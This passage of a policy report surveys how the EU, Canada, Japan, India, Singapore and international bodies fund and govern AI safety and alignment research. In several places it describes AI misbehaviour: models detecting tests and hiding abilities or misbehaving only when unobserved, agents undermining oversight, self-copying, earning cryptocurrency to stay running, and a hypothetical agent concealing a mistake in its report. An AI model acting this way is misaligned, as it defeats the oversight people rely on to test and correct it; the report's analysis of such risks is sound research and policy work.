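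The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recall as a possibility in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise recall in connection with specific incidents.

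The office has few people for this work. Soares reports that 38 of its 145 staff work on AI safety and that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They also recommended that the office copy Britain's higher pay and active recruitment, and set up a unit to follow developments in frontier AI, a task they said was not currently assigned to anyone.

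The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. The office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI systems. This expertise should help the office recognise weak evidence, but a part-time panel can't replace staff who read company reports and run tests every day.

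### What the EU's AI plans pay for

The Commission presents the AI Act as part of a wider package that includes the AI Continent Action Plan, its April 2025 strategy for developing AI. The plan's five main areas are computing infrastructure, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules. It aims to mobilise €200 billion in public and private investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Safety research is not one of the five areas, though researchers could use some of the computing power for it.

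The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025, with about €1 billion to encourage the adoption of AI in public services and in industries such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. It also promised an initiative to bring together Europe's leading developers of frontier AI. The strategy aims to make Europe more competitive and leaves most questions of model safety to the AI Act.

A strategy for AI in science, published the same day, offers alignment researchers more. It created RAISE, a scheme that pools computing power, data, funding and researchers from across Europe, with up to €600 million for access to computing power. The Commission also aims to double annual AI spending under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to more than €3 billion. RAISE covers basic research on AI itself as well as its use in other sciences, so alignment projects could fit, but they would compete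 with work on materials, medicine and better models.

Calls for proposals are more informative than the strategies because they specify what researchers can be paid to do. In 2024, Horizon Europe opened two AI calls, one offering €50 million to expand the abilities of large models and the kinds of data they can handle, and another offering €15 million for "Explainable and Robust AI". Explainability overlaps with interpretability, but it often means giving users a reason for a decision, which is easier than finding out how a model works internally. Neither call's title mentions alignment. The 2025 programme added a topic on methods for assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which is closer to what the AI Office needs.

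Horizon Europe also funded ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on secure and safe AI that started in 2022. Its main themes are robustness, privacy, and human agency and oversight. Individual scientists can apply to the European Research Council for money for alignment research, since it lets applicants choose their own subjects. Searching only for calls with "alignment" in the title therefore understates how much alignment research the EU could fund, and probably how much it does fund.

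The most direct link between the AI Act and public spending is a 2025 tender from the AI Office, worth about €9 million. It sought technical help in six areas, including loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and software for testing agents. The contractors are to model risks, build evaluation tools and monitor developments. If the money were split equally, loss of control would receive about €1.5 million, enough for a small team to develop and run tests but not for a broad programme of alignment research.

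### Does regulation pull research towards compliance?

Critics of safety regulation argue that it turns researchers into compliance staff. A company has to finish its tests and report before a launch, so it will favour methods that produce results on time over basic questions that may take years. The AI Office is using its tender to buy evaluation tools for the same reason. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has released a sample safety framework that is based on a draft of the Code and that any developer can copy. This saves paperwork, but a company could adopt the whole document without learning anything new about its model.

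Parts of the Code could make this worse. A company may skip outside testing if its model scores no higher on light benchmarks than one already judged safe and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A new model could pass those benchmarks and still be less well aligned, and a company that doesn't study the model's tendencies closely is less likely to notice this. Formal European standards may eventually give companies another way to show compliance. If these standards specify particular tests and committees update them slowly, companies will have little reason to pay for better tests.

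Several of the Code's requirements depend on basic research. Minimising deception in tests requires studying how models deceive, and interpretability may be needed to find out whether good behaviour is genuine. The Code also lists emerging safeguards, including mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, which resemble the work that Britain's ARIA funds. One of its opening principles encourages companies to advance the science of safety, though this is much weaker than a duty.

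The Code may help independent researchers even more. After release, companies must give enough qualified outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the models' written reasoning where available, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access addresses one of the main obstacles to alignment research outside the companies. It is for studying systemic risks, but these include loss of control, so basic work on deception or power-seeking could qualify.

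There is little evidence so far that the Act has displaced alignment research. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and Strauss and colleagues found that company research was concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing before then. Showing displacement would require evidence that researchers or budgets had moved from basic questions to compliance. Staff shortages make some shift to compliance work plausible, particularly in small companies, but a company under legal pressure can also hire more people.

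Much depends on what the AI Office accepts as proof of safety. If a company reports that its model passed every test for power-seeking, the office could approve the report or ask how the company knows that the model didn't recognise the tests. Requiring a good answer would give companies a reason to fund the research needed to provide one, while approving the report without it would encourage less rigorous tests. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect loss of control just because there has been no visible warning.

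Even if strictly enforced, the AI Act gives companies little reason to pay for theoretical research that doesn't affect their own next model, so Horizon Europe and national research councils still have to fund much of that work.

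## Canada, Japan and India: national safety institutes and their research

Canada, Japan and India have none of the leading frontier AI companies, but each has a national AI plan and a safety institute. Canada funds alignment research and promised far more money for it in 2026. Japan's institute mostly tests systems and writes guidance. India has put its small safety budget into tools against bias, deepfakes and privacy leaks.

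### Canada's institute and its research programme

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with an initial C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute is an office inside the industry department, ISED, and relies on others for most of its research. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, describes two research streams. CIFAR, an independent research organisation, manages projects that scientists propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses.

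ISED lists AI systems that may "hinder human oversight" among the institute's concerns, which is unusually close to the language of safety researchers. But no law gives the institute any powers. An earlier government's bill on "high-impact" AI systems lapsed before the 2025 election. The Logic reported that, when the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would ask to test models before release.

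CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the original budget. That leaves less than C$5 million a year for everything else, including the office and the National Research Council's projects. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that CIFAR's programme would start with current and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility of very intelligent AI threatening humanity's survival.

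The first year's grants reflect that choice. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten received one-year "Catalyst" grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other C$1.4 million was split equally between two research networks (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). One works on AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects unfairly, and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence. So more than half of the money went to AI ethics or the detection of fakes. The Catalyst grants were more varied and included work on alignment through debate.

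Davidson lists loss of human control among the risks the programme covers, but none of the projects she highlights addresses it. One team is building a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, is working on safeguards for users of companion chatbots. The Vector Institute in Toronto tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

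### Four Canadian alignment grants

Canada made its clearest commitment to alignment by joining Britain's Alignment Project in July 2025. It joined with C$1 million from its AI safety institute's budget, paid through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. That is about 2% of the fund. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the four Canadian projects it supports. Each gets C$165,000 for one year and may get a second year. If the C$1 million has to cover everything, only two projects can be extended.

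Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together. Two agents that behave well when tested separately may still reach a bad result when they respond to each other.

At the University of Alberta, Linglong Kong is studying what to do when a model starts to misbehave after release. The usual remedy is more training on examples of the right behaviour. Kong wants to find out whether this correction is reliable or whether models need more basic safeguards. Either answer would be equally useful to governments, because a regulator that orders a company to fix a model needs to know whether the fix will last.

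Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, plans to train AI on simulated data from particle physics. Nobody knows exactly which patterns a model should find in ordinary text, but Kahn can choose the patterns in simulated data in advance and check whether the model has learned them or only something that gives similar answers. This research is far from making chatbots safer, but the same question arises whenever a model does well in tests.

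Bei Jiang, at Alberta, is working on failures so rare that ordinary testing will never show them. Statisticians already have tools for this in other fields. One of them, known as splitting, breaks a rare failure into stages that are each more common:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(\text{failure} \mid A_2)$$

An agent that handles refunds might misread a rule (stage *A*₁), then pay out money without asking anyone (*A*₂), and finally hide the mistake in its report. If 1 in 100 cases reaches the first stage, and each later stage follows the previous one 1 time in 100, the whole failure happens once in a million cases. A tester could run 3,000 cases, save the 30 or so that reach the first stage, and restart each one 100 times from that point. Repeating this for the last stage brings the total to about 9,000 runs. Under ideal conditions, this gives roughly the same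 precision as 10 million ordinary tests.

Splitting works only if there are warning signs before the failure. A model that behaves perfectly until it detects that it is not being tested has no early stages to count, so its failure rate would appear to be zero.

### The new strategy and the money for LawZero

Canada published a new national strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is mainly about adoption. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and it sees public distrust as a major obstacle. Canada ranked 42nd out of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The strategy therefore treats safety as a condition for getting people to use the technology.

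In its AI strategy, the Canadian government promises C$50 million to expand the safety institute so that it can track emerging risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of models. The government does not say how much of this is for research or over how many years it will spend the money. CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’* (2026) puts the whole strategy at C$2.3 billion, so the institute's share is about 2%. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI also gets C$50 million, and subsidised computing power for smaller companies gets C$700 million.

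The strategy's key actions also include support for Canadian foundation models "built with safety at their core", though this action has no budget. The strategy names two Canadian organisations at the frontier: LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, and Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses and governments. LawZero's "Scientist AI" is meant to monitor companies' AI agents.

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Canada's share is C$150 million (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026), which is three times the institute's original five-year budget and more than five times what CIFAR received. The full C$300 million is a little over US$200 million. That is about half of Fox's upper limit for the world's yearly alignment spending, though LawZero will presumably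 spend it over several years.

In February, AI minister Evan Solomon said that the Canadian government had already signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026). The same month, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. The two countries' funding will now pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

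The computing infrastructure matters most for research. A university team with C$165,000 has to study models that somebody else built, whereas LawZero should be able to train large models to its own design. But the government is relying heavily on one organisation and one approach. If a system without aims of its own can't do useful work, or can't keep up with the agents it is supposed to monitor, most of Canada's public money for alignment will have gone to testing an approach that failed. Spending a tenth of that money through CIFAR's programme would pay for about 90 grants the size of those for the four alignment projects.

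LawZero's new role is also in some tension with its independence. It became a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, but two governments will now probably be its largest funders. The strategy discusses LawZero under "Scaling Canadian champions" and suggests that such research could become a world-leading product if "scaled commercially". A sponsor that wants a product to export may be impatient with slow theoretical work.

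### Japan: a law, a plan and a testing institute

Japan, unlike Canada, has an AI law. Its parliament passed the AI promotion act in May 2025, and Article 18 requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI. The act mainly aims to encourage research and use. It asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no fines for those that don't.

Slides by Minoru Kiuchi, then the science and technology minister, describe the government's approach to safety in July 2025. The government would write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles that Japan promoted through the G7. It would also investigate problems and advise companies and the public. Kiuchi's list of risks includes crime, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks, disinformation, jobs, education and copyright, but not loss of control.

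Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan promises "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI" in its subtitle, and sets the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world in its first chapter. As a cabinet decision, it binds ministries but adds no duties for companies.

Tanabe (2026) compared the plan with the OECD's AI principles to determine what it means by "trustworthy AI". *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* reports that the plan emphasises human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. An emphasis on "human-centred values" could lead to alignment research, but in documents of this kind the phrase more often means that AI should respect people's rights.

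The official Japanese summary of the plan lists its governance measures as guidelines, investigations and advice under the new law, a stronger AI Safety Institute, and international cooperation, including with Southeast Asia. It also calls for developing trustworthy foundation models in Japan, a goal that could bring funding for some safety research. The education ministry already funds a centre at the National Institute of Informatics that builds open Japanese language models and studies how to make them transparent and reliable, which overlaps with interpretability research. Still, alignment is not one of the plan's main research goals, and Japan's contribution to the field is mostly guidance and testing.

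Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, does the testing. The Cabinet Office (2026) calls for strengthening it as an "evaluation foundation". The institute's early publications were practical. One guide lists what developers should check, including harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy, security, explainability and robustness. Another explains how to organise "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that wants to put a chatbot on its website could use both guides straight away, but they offer less help in finding out whether a model hides its abilities from its testers.

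The institute is also small. The Legal Wire reported in December 2025 that it had roughly 30 staff and that the draft plan would "immediately" double this number. Even then it would be much smaller than Britain's. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), the expansion was meant to ease public concern about AI, which is close to Canada's reason for expanding its own institute. Anyone can check whether the staff has grown, but the staffing target doesn't set a budget for research.

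Japan plans to revise the plan every year for the time being, so its priorities can change quickly. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version by summer 2026, with investment targets, reforms, training and a data strategy. Her request, as quoted in an April Cabinet Office discussion paper, does not mention the safety institute, but officials made the institute one of six themes for the revision and held three meetings on it between February and the end of March. The revised plan followed in July. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) opens it with a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, which are the problems the government mainly wants AI to solve.

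### India: thirteen projects, none of them on alignment

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 as a five-year spending programme worth about ₹10,372 crore, or roughly $1.25 billion (a crore is 10 million rupees). One of its seven parts, "Safe and Trusted AI", received ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), which is 0.2% of the total, compared with 44% for computing power.

In January 2025 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI Safety Institute. The IndiaAI Mission coordinates research by universities and other partners, and the institute has no large laboratory of its own. This arrangement costs little and suits a big country whose experts work in many cities, but it makes it harder to build a team that can set aside other work for two weeks to examine a new model, as Britain's institute often does. The mission's original budget, set ten months before the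 announcement, has no separate line for the institute.

The projects are the best guide to what India means by safety. The mission chose eight in October 2024 and another five in 2025.

| Subject | Projects | What they work on |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 4 | Synthetic data to correct biased datasets; bias in healthcare; tools for measuring fairness; gender bias in language models for farming |
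| Deepfakes and forgery | 3 | A general detection system; fake video, audio and signatures; fake voices in real time |
| Auditing and testing | 3 | Audits that involve affected people; risk assessment for language models; security testing of generative AI |
| Privacy and explainability | 2 | Learning from data without exposing it; explainable AI for security uses |
| Unlearning | 1 | Removing material from generative models |
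| Alignment | 0 | |

Sorting the projects by title takes some judgment because several cover more than one subject, but any reasonable sorting would show little alignment research. More than half of the projects are about bias or fakes, and Canada's two largest CIFAR grants would fit in the same two categories.

The unlearning project, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, is one of the closest to frontier safety. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Retraining a large model from the beginning without that material is far too expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. Unlearning could remove a person's private data, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. However, a model may stop showing knowledge that it still has, and a little further training can bring that knowledge back. The three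 testing projects could also be useful to a safety institute, particularly if they produce tools that work in Indian languages.

India's choices make sense for a government that wants to use AI in farming, health and public services soon. Farming advice that is worse for women and fraud using cloned voices are immediate problems. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also list loss of control as a risk, but none of the 13 projects is mainly about it. By the end of 2025, the programme had produced research projects and the framework for an institute, but no evaluations of frontier models comparable to Britain's.

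### Specialising without a frontier model

Catherine Régis, co-director of CIFAR's safety programme, argues for specialising. In an interview reported by CKOM, she worried that governments were shifting attention from safety to adoption, but thought Canada could use its research strength as soft power. A country's scientists can discover something every developer needs even if the country doesn't build the best models.

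Each of the three countries has an obvious field to specialize in. Canada has the theorists and statisticians. Japan's plan strongly emphasizes "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, and the country has decades of experience with industrial robots that work near people. India has hundreds of millions of people who will use AI in languages other than English. Companies do much of their safety training in English, and safeguards often work less well in languages with less training data. Testers in Chennai are more likely than testers in California to notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil. So far, only Canada has spent much on its specialism.

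Events in 2026 showed that researchers outside the United States can lose access to American companies' models. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Anthropic shut off some of its models for everybody because it could not reliably keep foreign nationals out. OpenAI's restriction was brief, and AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reported that the company would release the models to the public on 9 July. While the restriction lasted, researchers in Toronto or Delhi whose experiments depended on one of those models had to wait.

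Public release doesn't solve the whole problem either. A paying customer can ask a model questions but can't see its internal workings, retrain it or remove its safeguards. This matters little for Jin's game theory and Kahn's simulated data, which hardly need commercial models. Kong has to retrain models, which is possible with open ones, and the best of these are only some months behind the leaders. Jiang's problem is harder because a failure rate applies only to the model on which it was measured. She could develop her methods on an open model, but to find the rate for a leading commercial system, she would need a very large number of runs on that system and perhaps the probabilities behind its answers, and the company can refuse both.

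Working with a better-connected ally is one way round this. In October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed their agreement on AI security. In the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026), they promise regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and their institutes will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. For Canada, this is a cheap way to learn from tests it could not run alone. But Britain's access depends on American companies and, as it discovered in September, on the American government.

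LawZero's new computing infrastructure is an expensive way for Canada to study a large model without needing anyone's permission. LawZero's models may not fail in the same ways as those of OpenAI or Anthropic. LawZero would still have to show that an overseer that works well on its own agents also works on other companies' systems, and it would need those companies' cooperation to do so.

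## International research agendas and safety reports

A ministry that wants to fund safety research has to know which problems are still open, and few ministries employ anyone who could tell them. International scientific documents can provide this information. The two most useful are the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the evidence on AI risks, and the Singapore Consensus, which lists research that could reduce them. Neither comes with funding or binds governments. But Chinese and American scientists work on both, whereas their governments resumed official talks on AI only in 2026.

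### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government held its first conference on safety research priorities in April 2025 and its second on 18 and 19 May 2026. The second produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July. Five of the 14 people on its steering committee work at organisations based in China. They include Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's standards group on AI safety, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also sat on the committee.

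Contributors to the consensus came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's IT ministry and CAICT, which tests AI for the Chinese government. No one from the US government is listed. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the consensus is among scientists and does not commit any company or state.

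The document began as a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, and was revised after several rounds of comments. This method works well for finding points that nearly everyone accepts, but tends to leave out ideas that divide the field. The document also excludes AI policy, so it doesn't cover whether developers should wait for safety research before building more capable systems.

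### Four areas of research

The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas, and the new one adds a fourth.

Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Its main difficulty is that tests show only the worst behaviour testers find, and the model may be capable of worse. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how strongly a version of GPT-4o pandered to its users. Researchers can uncover more of this behaviour by testing versions without safeguards or by slightly changing a model's internal numbers, but no established method gives high confidence about the worst case.

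The second area is building trustworthy systems, which includes most alignment research. The *Consensus* borrows this area's structure from safety engineering. Developers specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. They also have to validate the specification itself. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still harm patients if those instructions don't distinguish urgent appointments from routine ones.

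The third area, control, means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it goes wrong. A growing problem is that developers use AI to supervise other AI. If the supervising AI shares the flaws of the system it watches, people may see reassuring reports from both, so the *Consensus* calls for ways to check the supervising AI.

The new area is societal resilience, or preparing for failures that aren't prevented. It covers incident reporting, faster repair of vulnerable software, and ways to identify agents so that people can trace their actions. The contributors made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had grown over the previous year. The change is reasonable, but it makes the agenda less useful as a guide to alignment spending, because a government could now follow the *Consensus* while spending its whole budget on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

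The 2026 edition also gives more attention to models that undermine tests or oversight and to open models, which it puts 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them no more permissions than they need and making sure people can interrupt them.

### The section on loss of control

The *Consensus* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This could happen because people gradually hand over control or because a system actively undermines their attempts to keep it. The definition is stricter than the everyday use of the term, since it excludes cases where an agent breaks out of a test and is then shut down.

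Researchers assess the risk by studying what a system can do and what it tends to do. The relevant abilities include evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money or computing power, and doing AI research. Newer experiments measure these abilities separately. For example, a tester can record how far an agent gets in copying itself with certain tools and a fixed budget. Such experiments are more informative than debating whether AI might one day escape, and a ministry can fund them. The writers still describe the field as "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", because success at one component doesn't show that a system could combine them all.

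The section also covers people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents. In projects such as Conway and Moltbook, agents already act with considerable independence, and some have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Aligning an agent with its owner would not solve this problem, since the agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Addressing it requires monitoring the wider ecosystem, which is one good reason for adding the fourth area.

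### From research areas to policy areas

Officials may have a budget for cybersecurity or child protection but rarely have one for "verification", so the 2026 edition includes a note that sorts the research by policy area, with references to the technical sections. The table gives one priority from each policy area.

| Policy area | Main concern | Example of a research priority |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Defence has to stay ahead of attack | Finding and repairing software flaws faster |
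| Biological and chemical security | Models could help novices make weapons | Measuring how much a model really helps an attacker |
| Child safety and image abuse | Known methods are not widely used | Safeguards that survive changes to an open model |
| Mental health and consumers | Harm to vulnerable users | Gradual trials before wide release, as with new drugs |
| Agents in the economy | Unreliability holds back adoption | Adversarial tests of several agents together |
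| Open models | Nobody can recall a released model | Lasting removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Loss of control | Developers are automating oversight | Tests that work even when a model recognises them |

The note is most useful where it describes what is holding an area back. For child safety, it says the science is fairly mature and the bottleneck is standards and adoption, so a government would probably achieve more with rules than with grants. For loss of control, it says the science is missing. The note also calls for ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable, and for measures of how far AI research has been automated.

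It has two weaknesses as a guide to spending. It doesn't rank the seven areas or suggest sums, so a finance ministry would also need something like O'Brien and colleagues' ratings. The people who write such a list also often work on the items in it. One priority, using AI systems without goals of their own as guardrails for agents, is the approach of Bengio's LawZero, and another member of LawZero contributed to the list. A funder should get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the idea.

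### Singapore's own strategy and money

Singapore published its first national AI strategy in 2019 and its second in December 2023. The second is mostly about using AI, training people and attracting companies, and it includes safety as part of a "trusted environment" for these activities. In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trust technologies, which cover privacy as well as AI.

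In January 2026 Singapore's government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. The money will fund basic research, including work on responsible AI, but also applied research and talent, so the total gives little indication of how much will be spent on safety.

The *Consensus* fits this strategy well. Singapore can't match American or Chinese spending on frontier models, but researchers from both countries are willing to meet there. Singapore's media and technology regulator helped run the secretariat and had a seat on the steering committee, so the country influences a far larger research agenda than it could fund alone.

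### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with the Montréal institute Mila. The second edition came out in February 2026 with an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The United States is not on the list of nominating countries, although researchers at American universities helped write the report and American companies reviewed it.

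Taking part commits a government to little, because the panel gives only technical feedback and the report recommends no policies. China's nomination therefore shows only an interest in the evidence. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but no Chinese developer. The *Singapore Consensus* has a wider range of Chinese participants.

Bengio and colleagues find that technical safeguards have improved but still have serious limits. Users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The report favours using several layers of safeguards. If three filters each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But a trick that works on all three would get an attacker past every layer, so researchers have to test the layers together.

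The biggest gaps in the evidence concern what happens outside the laboratory. For example, the report finds little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams and blackmail are, even though the harms are well documented. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but these frameworks describe what companies plan to do, and outsiders often can't see how well the safeguards work in practice.

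Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Research funding largely avoids this dilemma because an unnecessary grant wastes some money and then ends, while a bad rule can last for years. The grant may also produce the evidence needed to write a good rule.

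### Do national funders use these documents?

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, wrote in a foreword to the February report that it is meant to help shape national strategies. India chose its 13 safety projects before the report appeared, so they can't be used to judge whether it does.

In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, cited the report in an essay arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter. The essay warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems. It could influence officials, but it does not fund research.

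Several of DARPA's research challenges closely resemble items in the *Consensus*, but DARPA credited other sources for them, and specialists who read the same papers would probably arrive at similar lists. A citation in a call for proposals would be much stronger evidence of influence.

The agendas more likely influence governments through their contributors. Zhou can bring ideas from the *Consensus* to his standards group, and staff from the British institute, which funds alignment research, also contributed. This influence is real but almost impossible to measure. Agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share several writers and one draws on the other.

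### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a forum where the institutes can turn shared priorities into joint work. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

It has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers tried common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore led the second, in which every member except the United States tested two open models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The testers also compared AI graders with human reviewers. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied with the language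 and the type of harm. A country that relies on English tests and automatic grading could therefore misjudge how safe a model is for its own citizens.

The third exercise tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The testers focused on problems with the testing methods instead of ranking the models. This was sensible, because institutes can't compare results until they agree on details such as how many attempts an agent gets and which tools it may use.

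In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done with their own names. It describes the joint tests accurately and probably makes membership easier for a US government that dislikes the old term. It also suggests a narrower purpose, since measuring a model's behaviour is only part of making it safe.

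China and India were outside the network when it changed its name. China's absence matters more for the network's purpose, because Chinese developers make many of the leading open models. The second exercise tested safeguards in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part. The China AI Safety and Development Association has no clear official mandate, which makes membership harder to arrange. Some member governments would also hesitate to share test results with Beijing.

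### China's proposals

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, calling for risk assessments, testing systems and the sharing of information about threats. It also called for more investment in research to improve the interpretability, transparency and safety of AI. That request is more explicit than anything in the 14th Five-Year Plan, then in force, but it is addressed to all countries and sets aside no Chinese money.

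On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises access to AI for developing countries and coordination of rules. The organization's work could include safety, but since its main purpose would be to spread AI, safety would probably be secondary, as it is in China's domestic plans.

Many governments have good reasons to be interested, since only one of the network's ten founding members, Kenya, is in Africa, and none is in Latin America. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China, argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. The United Nations offers a wider alternative to both groups, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their report partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

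### The China–US dialogue

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held formal talks on AI risks only once, in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, they agreed to start a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they didn't begin for about four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

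The two countries made a more definite plan during Xi's visit to Washington that month, agreeing to hold another round of talks by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same plans for talks and a reporting channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

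A week before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention this agreement but reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI security risks and repeated that AI must always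 remain under human control. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods or a separate session of the dialogue. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have restarted a relationship but have not yet led to any known joint research. Trade officials have done much of the work, and they are better placed to negotiate tariffs than to compare tests for deception in AI systems.

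### What rivals could share

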